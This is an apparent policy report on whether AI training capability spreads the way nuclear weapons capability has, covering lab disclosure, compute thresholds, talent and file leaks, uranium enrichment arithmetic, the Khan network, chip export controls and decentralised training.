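Cottier acknowledges that many of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten and that his study covers only one type of model over two years.

### What developers publish now

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models (at the time Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would publish less on average than they had over the previous three years. He expected them to do so to protect their lead and intellectual property, to avoid attracting regulation, and out of concern about misuse.

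He was soon proved right. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier labs are disclosing less.

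However, the forecast covered only the leaders, and some of their followers have become very open. In a December 2024 report, DeepSeek described V3's design and training methods. It reported that the final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later, DeepSeek published a report explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason. OpenAI had not disclosed how it did this for o1. DeepSeek did not publish the training data for either model.

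Some projects publish their code, weights, data and development process. One is Apertus, which two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × N × D, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, some 20 times as many as GPT-3. In 2022 Cottier was 85% confident that no university, state lab or independent group had built a GPT-3-like model without a well-funded company's involvement. Apertus isn't meant to compete with frontier models, though.

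AI developers are also publishing their tacit knowledge. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that Hugging Face spent more than six months and a year of GPU time on a free guide of nearly 100 pages, based on over 4,000 experiments. Meta released the logbook of its OPT-175B training run, which records crashes and restarts. Beginners can learn from such documents much of what engineers could previously learn only from colleagues. But they describe training at the scale their writers have worked at, and Hugging Face's experiments used at most 512 GPUs.

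### Counting the organisations that have done it

No one can count the people who know how to train a frontier model, but Epoch AI counts models by the compute used to train them.

The lowest threshold in common use is 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took to train. In the September 2026 data behind Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), 20 countries and territories have at least one model above it, including Bulgaria, Finland, Ukraine and Switzerland. A model counts for every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so some countries may be on the list only because they helped with somebody else's project. But Our World in Data warns that the count may also miss secret models. Training at this scale now costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a university department could raise.

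The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models above this threshold, the newest from mid-2025, plus 22 that might be. The 33 come from 12 developers: seven American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The number of models has almost certainly grown since mid-2025, and Epoch AI's projections suggest that any rule with a fixed threshold will apply to many models.

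Only xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶ in that list, and Claude's is speculative. Epoch AI gives no figure for several of OpenAI's and Google's strongest models, some of which may also exceed 10²⁶.

Compute is an imperfect sign of skill. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI aren't among the 12, although they have made some of the best open models in the world. DeepSeek trained R1 with less than half the compute that would have put it on the list. Aramco is on the list, but none of the studies of lag earlier in this report mentions its model. Compute estimates are also often uncertain. When Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

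A fixed threshold also gets easier to reach every year, while the frontier moves. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one of the ten with the most training compute at the time of its release. Under that definition, at most ten developers can be at the frontier at any one time, however many people learn the methods.

### From GPT-2 to a frontier run

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld its largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared misuse. That summer two graduates of Brown University replicated it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. One of them later said that a high-school student with enough money could do the same with Nvidia's free training code. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced it in 24 hours for $672 on a rented machine with eight GPUs. By early 2026 his nanochat project could train a model for about $73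 that matched GPT-2's test scores.

An enthusiast can now train GPT-2 for the price of a dinner for two. Karpathy's 2024 run processed about 32 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took about 1.6 million times as many.

Training at that scale is a different kind of work because machines break so often. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about twice an hour, while Karpathy's eight GPUs would stop once in nearly nine months.

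To survive these stops, a run saves its state at intervals and restarts from the latest save. If stops come at random, λ times an hour on average, and the run saves every T hours, then each stretch of T hours takes on average

(e^(λT) − 1) ÷ λ hours

to complete, ignoring the time needed to save and restart. With two stops an hour and a save every hour, training takes about 3.2 times as long as planned. With a save every five minutes, it takes only 9% longer. But a large run's state can fill many terabytes, so saving it that often without slowing the training is a difficult engineering problem of its own. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a course at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, planned about 30 minutes on starting a run and 60 on keeping it alive, with topics such as failures, shared file systems and automatic restarts.

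An engineer can't practise this on eight GPUs, where the problem hardly occurs. Only people who have worked for the few organisations with clusters of 100,000 GPUs have practised it at that scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The know-how for training GPT-2 is now common, but only people whose employers could afford a run at today's frontier know how to do one.

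### Staff who leave and files that leave with them

People who know how to train frontier models change employers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind. Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and most of its staff in March 2024, four months after Inflection announced a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

This resembles how nuclear know-how has usually spread. Countries that built the bomb, or came close, almost always relied on their own scientists and sent some of them abroad to train. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads trained at Argonne, which now teaches people how to look after large training runs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave and sell their skills to would-be nuclear states, but Carrigan reports that this exodus never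 happened.

A lab that hires one researcher from a rival rarely gains all of the rival's know-how, because no single employee knows how a whole training run works. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) says that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together, so constant departures harm labs. A newspaper report quoted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* describes the leading researchers' shared "tribal knowledge" as almost impossible to replicate. It also describes researchers from rival labs living together in group houses in San Francisco and discussing papers, which suggests that at least some of this knowledge passes between companies.

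Companies have more legal protection for their files than for their employees' skills. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account, and a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. But a company generally can't stop former employees from using skills they gained on the job. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, also won't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

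RAND, a research institute, thinks a lab's ideas are harder to guard than its weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but algorithmic insights are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. RAND warns that stealing such insights could save an adversary years of work, though it thinks companies can do something about it. A stolen insight is most useful to a rival that already has the skill and the chips to use it. A thief who took Google's files but had never run a large cluster would be in the same position as the Iranian engineers who had centrifuge designs.

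### A new laboratory with money and every paper

Suppose a rich investor founds a laboratory with plenty of chips, every published paper, all the freely available code and good programmers who have never trained a large model. If everyone knows how to train a frontier model, this laboratory should soon produce one.

A new laboratory with no experienced staff could train a copy of GPT-2 in its first week. A GPT-3-like model would take longer and waste a good deal of compute, though the free manuals now cover most of what the laboratory needs. Cottier thought that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 needed about four people with some experience, even with a generous budget. The laboratory would have to gain that experience from its own failures.

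Aramco, a well-funded newcomer, used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, more than DeepSeek used for R1, but did not produce a model that outsiders rank near the frontier. This is weak evidence about what Aramco could have done, because an oil company has its own uses for AI and may never have wanted a frontier model.

DeepSeek is a better test, and the best evidence that a newcomer can succeed. It started in 2023, recruited mainly young graduates of Chinese universities and, about 18 months later, matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. But its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs, and DeepSeek inherited staff who had spent years running such machines.

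Meta's difficulties are evidence against the claim. By 2025 it had trained OPT-175B and several generations of Llama, and it had more chips than almost anyone. Its Llama 4 models still disappointed, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, tried to hire the field's best-known researchers from his rivals. Law in Action's newspaper report says that many took the meeting but that he had little success with the biggest names. Meta had access to all the published research and years of its own experience, yet it was willing to pay enormous sums for what a few other people knew. It was surely paying in part to get ideas sooner that would become public within a year or so.

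Judging from these cases, the imaginary laboratory might need around two years to produce a model that trails the frontier by a year or more. It would catch up sooner if it hired even a few experienced people, which a well-funded laboratory would do immediately. If it only wanted to use a strong model, it could download one.

AI models might shorten the apprenticeship. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can work out the unspoken rules behind experts' decisions and write them down as concrete steps that help novices. If a model learned to diagnose failing training runs, anyone with its weights would have a copy of the skill, even if nobody could put it into words. The model would probably need to learn from records of many large runs that went wrong, which the companies that have them rarely publish.

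## How uranium enrichment limits the spread of nuclear weapons

Physics students can learn from textbooks how an atomic bomb works, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is that a bomb needs several kilograms of a material that is very hard to make. This is the best-known case of the scarce-input model, the view that a technology spreads only as fast as its hardest-to-get input does. (The next section asks whether AI chips are such an input.)

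### Why the material matters more than the physics

An atomic bomb releases energy through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each splitting atom split other atoms. Uranium-235 can sustain such a reaction, but it makes up only 0.71% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons.

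Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two kinds of uranium because they react in the same way. Enrichment plants instead turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and repeatedly use the difference in weight between the two kinds of atom, which is little more than 1%, to separate them.

Making the fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008). The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent most of its money on plants for making uranium-235 and plutonium. Its physicists were so confident in their uranium bomb's design that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without testing one first. Smaller and lighter warheads require much more practised skill.

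Plutonium is the other possible material. Reactors make it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the used fuel. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, notes that the first four nuclear powers relied mostly on plutonium. China, South Africa and Pakistan all used enriched uranium for their first weapons. A reactor gives off a lot of heat, which makes it hard to hide.

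### Measuring the work of enrichment

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The unit isn't an amount of energy. It expresses how much separating a plant has done, given the mass and grade of everything that went in and came out. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, then

separative work = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

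where each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material and V is the value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material gets purer in either kind of uranium.

A typical uranium weapon needs 25 kg at 90%, according to Georgia Tech. Suppose a plant makes this amount from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% of uranium-235 in the waste. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out again, so the plant needs

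F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg of natural uranium

and produces 5,431 kg of waste. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,820 SWU

The same formula shows how much of this work is complete at each grade along the way.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium left to process | Work done so far | Share of total work |
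|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% (natural) | 5,456 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 3.5% (reactor fuel) | 701 kg | 3,040 SWU | 63% |
| 20% | 114 kg | 4,360 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 38 kg | 4,710 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapon grade) | 25 kg | 4,820 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 3.5% for reactor fuel takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Most of the work goes into removing uranium-238, and this step removes more than 4,700 kg of it. A country in a hurry could reduce the remaining work by discarding more uranium-235 in the last step. If it left that waste at natural grade, the work done to reach 3.5% would be 72% of the total. This is why Physics Today estimates that a state starting from reactor fuel could make weapon material about three times faster than one starting from natural uranium.

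Fuelling reactors also takes far more enrichment work than making a few bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* estimates that a plant just big enough to fuel one power station could make material for about 20 bombs a year.

### What makes the material controllable

The first enrichment plants were enormous. In gaseous diffusion, the main method until centrifuges replaced it, pumps push the gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, get through slightly faster. Each barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4%. Reaching weapon grade requires raising that ratio about 1,260-fold, which takes at least 1,800 barriers in a row. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit,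 according to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Few countries could have afforded such a plant, and it would have been very hard to hide.

Enrichment also needs specialised parts, such as high-strength metal tubes and vacuum pumps, and governments can block their export. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required all member states to have export controls on such technology. Orders for parts can also reveal an enrichment programme, though they are easy to misread. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* compares two orders for aluminium tubes. The dimensions of North Korea's tubes suggested they were for centrifuges, and samples it later gave the United States carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq's tubes, which American officials cited as evidence of a nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion,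 were for rocket motors.

Inspectors can weigh and account for uranium. If a plant takes in 5,456 kg of natural uranium and declares 701 kg of reactor fuel, there should be 4,755 kg of waste at 0.3%. Any shortfall means some uranium is missing or the plant has enriched some of it further than its owners admit. This check doesn't cover uranium the inspectors don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out these inspections, can't physically stop a state from misusing its plant, so it tries to detect misuse early enough for other governments to act. That is difficult with centrifuges, because a plant designed for reactor fuel could begin making weapon-grade uranium within days.

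### How centrifuges shrank the plant

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins very fast, so heavier molecules press harder against its wall and lighter ones collect nearer the middle. Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia first separated isotopes (atoms of one element with different weights) this way in 1934, using chlorine. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but abandoned them because no bearings were yet reliable at such speeds. After the war Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped develop a bearing that worked. He was free by 1956, and he worked with Beams in Virginia from 1958 to 1960.

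Centrifuges separate so much more at each step that 30 to 40 steps are enough for weapon grade. A centrifuge plant also uses only about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a restaurant, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant, according to Physics Today. In 1960 John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant could fit in a simple building that would be hard to notice. The United States then persuaded its allies to classify centrifuge research, but it had already published most of the basic information. Nine countries had working programmes within a decade, according to Kemp's chapter.

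Centrifuges vary enormously in output. Iran's early model manages about 0.8 SWU a year, so making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a year would take about 6,000 of them. By 2004 the best machines of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, were approaching 100 SWU a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. About 50 of those could make the same amount. A centrifuge's output rises steeply with its speed, and only very strong materials can survive the highest speeds, so export controls affect the best centrifuges much more than the simplest ones.

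### The case that enrichment is no longer scarce

Kemp (2014) makes the strongest challenge to the scarce-input model. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and he concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s.

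According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's book, 17 of the 20 countries that successfully acquired centrifuges began with small, simple machines that export controls don't effectively cover. Fourteen developed them, without foreign help, to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one or two years. In the passage that Milan quotes, Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

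He also relies on once-secret American and British government studies. In one of them, *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) judged that countries without nuclear weapons could feasibly enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant. A plant making 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would cover at most three-quarters of an acre and, with one of the models they considered, cost $43.5 million to build.

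However, controls could still have stopped many countries in 1964. Levin and colleagues also sorted countries by how industrialized they were, and only the most industrialized group could manage without help. The middle group would probably have to import some of the equipment, and the least industrialized countries would need to buy finished centrifuges and hire foreign advisers. Levin and colleagues recommended keeping centrifuge research secret and controlling exports. They also judged that inspections would probably prevent a secret plant in any country without its own uranium ore.

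Kemp argues that the technology has stayed the same while countries' abilities have grown. This is plausible, since tools that were state of the art in 1960 are now ordinary. But the programmes he lists as starting in the 1960s and 1970s include those of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Australia and Italy, which were already rich industrial countries. Their success is weaker evidence of what a poor country could do on its own. Kemp wouldn't abolish the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they still slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb.

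### Why so few states have built the bomb

If many states could enrich uranium for weapons, most of them have probably chosen not to. Montgomery names Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored the idea and went no further, apparently because they lacked a clear motive. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries with centrifuges seem satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they ever need one. He thinks they value their economic and security ties with the United States and its allies more than a bomb.

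The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty turns these choices into legal commitments. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. This count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, broke it and now has nuclear weapons.

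Nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less successful over time. Successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those that began later took about 17, according to Outside the Beltway's *Iran Nukes*. Hymans (2012) reports in *Achieving nuclear ambitions* that at least half of the projects launched since 1970 have failed outright. If technical difficulty were decisive, the political scientist Jacques Hymans points out in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, later projects should have been quicker and more successful than early ones.

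Hymans blames management. Early projects were mostly run by states whose professional civil services let scientists work, while many later ones were run under dictators who interfered. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes two of his cases. China gave its programme high priority and a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, and tested a device after about half a decade. Yugoslavia's programme was poorly organised and lost scientists to the West. Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb in 1974, but they failed.

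The dates alone aren't enough to show that management was the cause, because later projects also tended to be in poorer countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Hymans accepted in a 2012 interview with The Diplomat that export controls and inspections have had some effect in recent years. Kemp similarly says that the hard part today is running a research programme, that this held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls make weaknesses in management worse. If so, controls matter most against badly run states, and well-run states have to be persuaded not to build weapons.

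### The Khan network

The A. Q. Khan network shows how much designs and parts alone can help a country enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco in the early 1970s. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers home to Pakistan, which used centrifuges to make the material for its first bomb. Khan later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He also made Iraq an offer, but Iraq suspected a trap and declined.

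Libya bought the most complete package but got the least out of it. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, and it later ordered 10,000 of a better model. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found the newer parts and a machine shop still in their boxes, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Iran received its first blueprints in about 1987 and didn't start testing a complete chain of 164 centrifuges until April 2006, although it suspended the work for part of that time.

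Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan first stole, and the plans were incomplete. The machine was also harder to make than the simple centrifuge that Pakistani engineers had been working on. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while simple home-grown designs took two on average. Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they followed one shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted it.

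Stolen designs did not give Libya or Iran a quick bomb, but Pakistan did get one. North Korea based its programme on the better of Khan's two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Nobody knows how long Pakistan or North Korea would have taken without Khan. The two-year average isn't a fair comparison, because it comes from countries that succeeded with simple machines on their own, and many of those countries had stronger industries than Pakistan.

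### A world with easy nukes

Even Kemp's cheapest plant takes millions of dollars, dozens of skilled people and tonnes of uranium, so none of these cases shows what would happen if a bomb needed no scarce input. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined physicists discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks civilisation would probably not survive, because even if governments tried to ban glass, metal or nuclear research, some people would still get the materials and a few of them would use the weapon.

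Bostrom's imagined world differs from ours only in how hard it is to get the material for a bomb, so the thought experiment isolates the effect of that difficulty. There are fewer than 200 states, and others can watch, threaten or bargain with each of them, so self-interest and treaties can restrain most states even when they could build a bomb. They would not restrain eight billion individuals. If one person in a million wanted to set off a nuclear explosion and could do it at home, there would be about 8,000 such people. Kemp may well be right that the difficulty of enrichment no longer explains why Sweden has no bomb, but it is still a large part of the reason why no private citizen has one.

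## Whether computing power is to AI what enrichment is to the bomb

If AI has a barrier like uranium enrichment, it is most likely computing power. Sastry and colleagues compare making chips from raw materials and using them to train a model to mining uranium and enriching it. They admit that the match is inexact, because chips do the processing and so are more like centrifuges. A data centre is more like an enrichment plant, and data is the material it processes.

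### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because training at the frontier takes large buildings and a lot of electricity. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chips at the time, which Sastry and colleagues calculate would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Data centres for such clusters can cost billions of dollars and cover several football fields, so satellites can find most of them. But satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, and most large ones run ordinary software.

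Compute can also be withheld, because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, and two people can't use the same computing power at once. Published methods are hard to restrict, and any number of people can use them at the same time. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Regulators can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, which they can't do with talent.

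Finally, advanced chips are easier to control than centrifuge parts in that very few companies supply them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips for other companies. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre GPUs. By contrast, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls.

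Sastry and colleagues consider a finished model hard to detect and quantify, so they want governments to act on chips before a model exists.

### Where the likeness fails

| | Uranium for a bomb | Compute for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input used up? | Each bomb uses up its own 25 kg or so | The chips are free for other work after training |
| Does the product copy itself freely? | No | Yes, for the price of a download |
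| Is there a sharp threshold? | Yes, the critical mass | None that anyone has found |
| Does the input have mass civilian use? | Yes, but at a lower grade | Yes, and with the same chips |
| Can outsiders inspect it? | They can weigh it and measure its grade | They can count chips but not easily see what the chips compute |

The biggest difference between computing power and enrichment is that a trained model can be copied. By the calculation in the last section, a hundred bombs take about 480,000 units of separative work, a hundred times as much as one, while a hundred copies of a model take no more training than one copy. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can skip the expensive training, but a bomb design doesn't remove the need for enriched uranium.

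A lump of uranium smaller than its critical mass loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a state with half the material it needs has no bomb. Halving a developer's compute, by contrast, makes its model only slightly worse. Some skills do appear suddenly as models grow, though researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so the legal thresholds are round numbers. They also go out of date, while the critical mass of uranium-235 does not change.

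Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see civilian use as a decisive difference between AI and nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. Peaceful and harmful AI systems can't be separated this way, because a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, since enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed for weapon grade. But inspectors can measure how far a sample has been enriched, while they have no instrument for measuring how harmful a model's next answer will be.

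Chip inspectors also lack some of the best tools that uranium inspectors have. Radioactivity helps customs officers find uranium at a port, but chips aren't radioactive. Inspectors can still set an upper limit on how much training a group of chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors set limits by weighing the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. If it sustains 30% of that in training, 20,000 of them perform about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, so their owner can't have used them for a larger training run in that time. Finding out what the chips did requires the owner's cooperation, constant access to the site, or monitoring technology that is still in its early stages.

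### Making a model, running one copy, running thousands

How much these differences matter depends on what someone wants to do. The need for compute limits who can train a frontier model or run thousands of copies of one, but it hardly limits who can run a single copy of a finished model.

Training at 10²⁶ operations takes those 20,000 chips for 100 days. Training at the scale of xAI's Grok 3, about 5 × 10²⁶, takes nearly 100,000. A company that wants them has to buy from a handful of suppliers or rent from one of a few cloud companies, and find enough electricity to run them. Like a centrifuge plant, this is a physical barrier, and at today's frontier it is far more expensive than the $20 million plant Kemp described.

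A small enough finished model can run on a laptop. Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to have great difficulty finding the computers that run individual copies, and they use this as an argument for regulating development as well as use.

Running many copies at once takes far more hardware. Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once in 2026. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, about the speed of gpt-oss-120b on a high-end laptop, together they would write 1.5 million tokens a second, or 130 billion a day. One laptop would need 82 years to produce one day's output, and 30,000 laptops at Apple's price of $7,099 each would cost $213 million.

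Data centres do this more efficiently, because a server can work on many requests together. If a server with eight H100s could handle 100 such agents, 30,000 agents would need 300 servers, or 2,400 chips drawing about 3 megawatts. At ten agents per server, they would need 24,000 chips and about 31 megawatts, more than Amazon's cluster. The number of agents per server depends on the model, and a frontier model takes much more computing power to run than gpt-oss-120b, but the operator needs a data centre in either case.

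Compute is therefore most like uranium when AI is used on a mass scale. Each additional agent needs its own chip time, just as each additional bomb needs its own 25 kg. But a customer can rent chip time by the hour. At the list prices AISI used, 30,000 attempts at its simulated attack on a company network would cost about $36,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.4 million with GLM-5.2. Many criminal groups could afford the cheaper option. A cloud company could stop them if it noticed and cut them off, and Sastry and colleagues propose that governments require cloud companies to know who their customers are and report very large users.

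Compute controls do little to prevent harms that don't require mass use of a model. A model has to design a dangerous pathogen or find a serious flaw in widely used software only once, because people can then copy the design or the exploit as easily as they copy weights.

### Stolen weights and smuggled chips

A thief who takes a closed model's weights gets the result of the whole training run without needing the 20,000 chips. The thief still has to run the model, which can take much more than a laptop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights alone fill 11 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. If the largest closed models have 10 trillion weights, the figure assumed in the forum post cited earlier, one would fill more than 60 H100s even at 4 bits per weight. A stolen model that size would be out of reach of most individuals but not of a company, a government or a well-funded gang. Running it would take hundreds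 of times fewer chips than training it did.

Chips can also get past export controls. Klyman and Piliero cite what they call Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American rules as evidence that companies strongly want loopholes. Most AI development happens on rented chips in somebody else's data centre, so a developer in a country under export controls may not need to import chips. Controls that cover only where the hardware goes do not apply to these rentals.

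A control on AI chips could keep track of 99.8% of the world's supply and still miss enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 20,000 needed for such a run are about 0.13% of that. Smugglers would have to gather the chips in one building with a 25-megawatt power supply, though, and intelligence agencies could look for it. The frontier also keeps moving, so an organisation with 20,000 smuggled chips could follow at some distance but probably not lead.

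Smuggled chips, unlike smuggled uranium, can also be reused. A state that has used its uranium in a bomb must find more to build another, but a smuggled cluster can train one model after another until it breaks or becomes too slow to be worth running.

### Training over the internet

Compute control would fail if thousands of people could train a frontier model together on their own machines, because there would be no data centre to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by one company across several of its own sites, which Google has already done with Gemini. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that companies want to use several sites because it is easier to find several places with spare electricity than one place with enough for the whole run. These runs are still easy to find because the data centres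 are huge.

The obstacle to training on scattered machines is communication. After each step of ordinary training, the chips combine what they have learned. Home connections upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, one of these exchanges would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The full training run needs around 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

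Researchers have reduced the data that machines must exchange to train a model together. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. Each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This cut the data sent in each exchange 146-fold, from 131,072 bits to 896 for every 4,096 changes. Because participants exchanged data only once every 30 steps, the run needed roughly 4,400 times less traffic than one that shares everything after every step. Anyone could join, and the software kept out cheats and faulty machines by testing on sample data whether each contribution improved the model.

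The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It trailed Llama 2 by four to five points on three of the other tests. Its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations by the formula 6 × N × D, roughly one and a half times as many as GPT-3 and a thousandth as many as Grok 3. The organisers expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, so these were not home computers. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells competing technology, says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, but it only began a public, checkable version of that run in March 2026.

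The best evidence on consumer machines is *Agora* (2026), which describes the training of Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 participants, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly what a dozen H100s would do in the same time at 30% of their rated speed. At that pace, a run the size of Grok 3's would take about 2,000 years. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported the AI researcher Ege Erdil's view that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, and nothing since has come close to proving him wrong.

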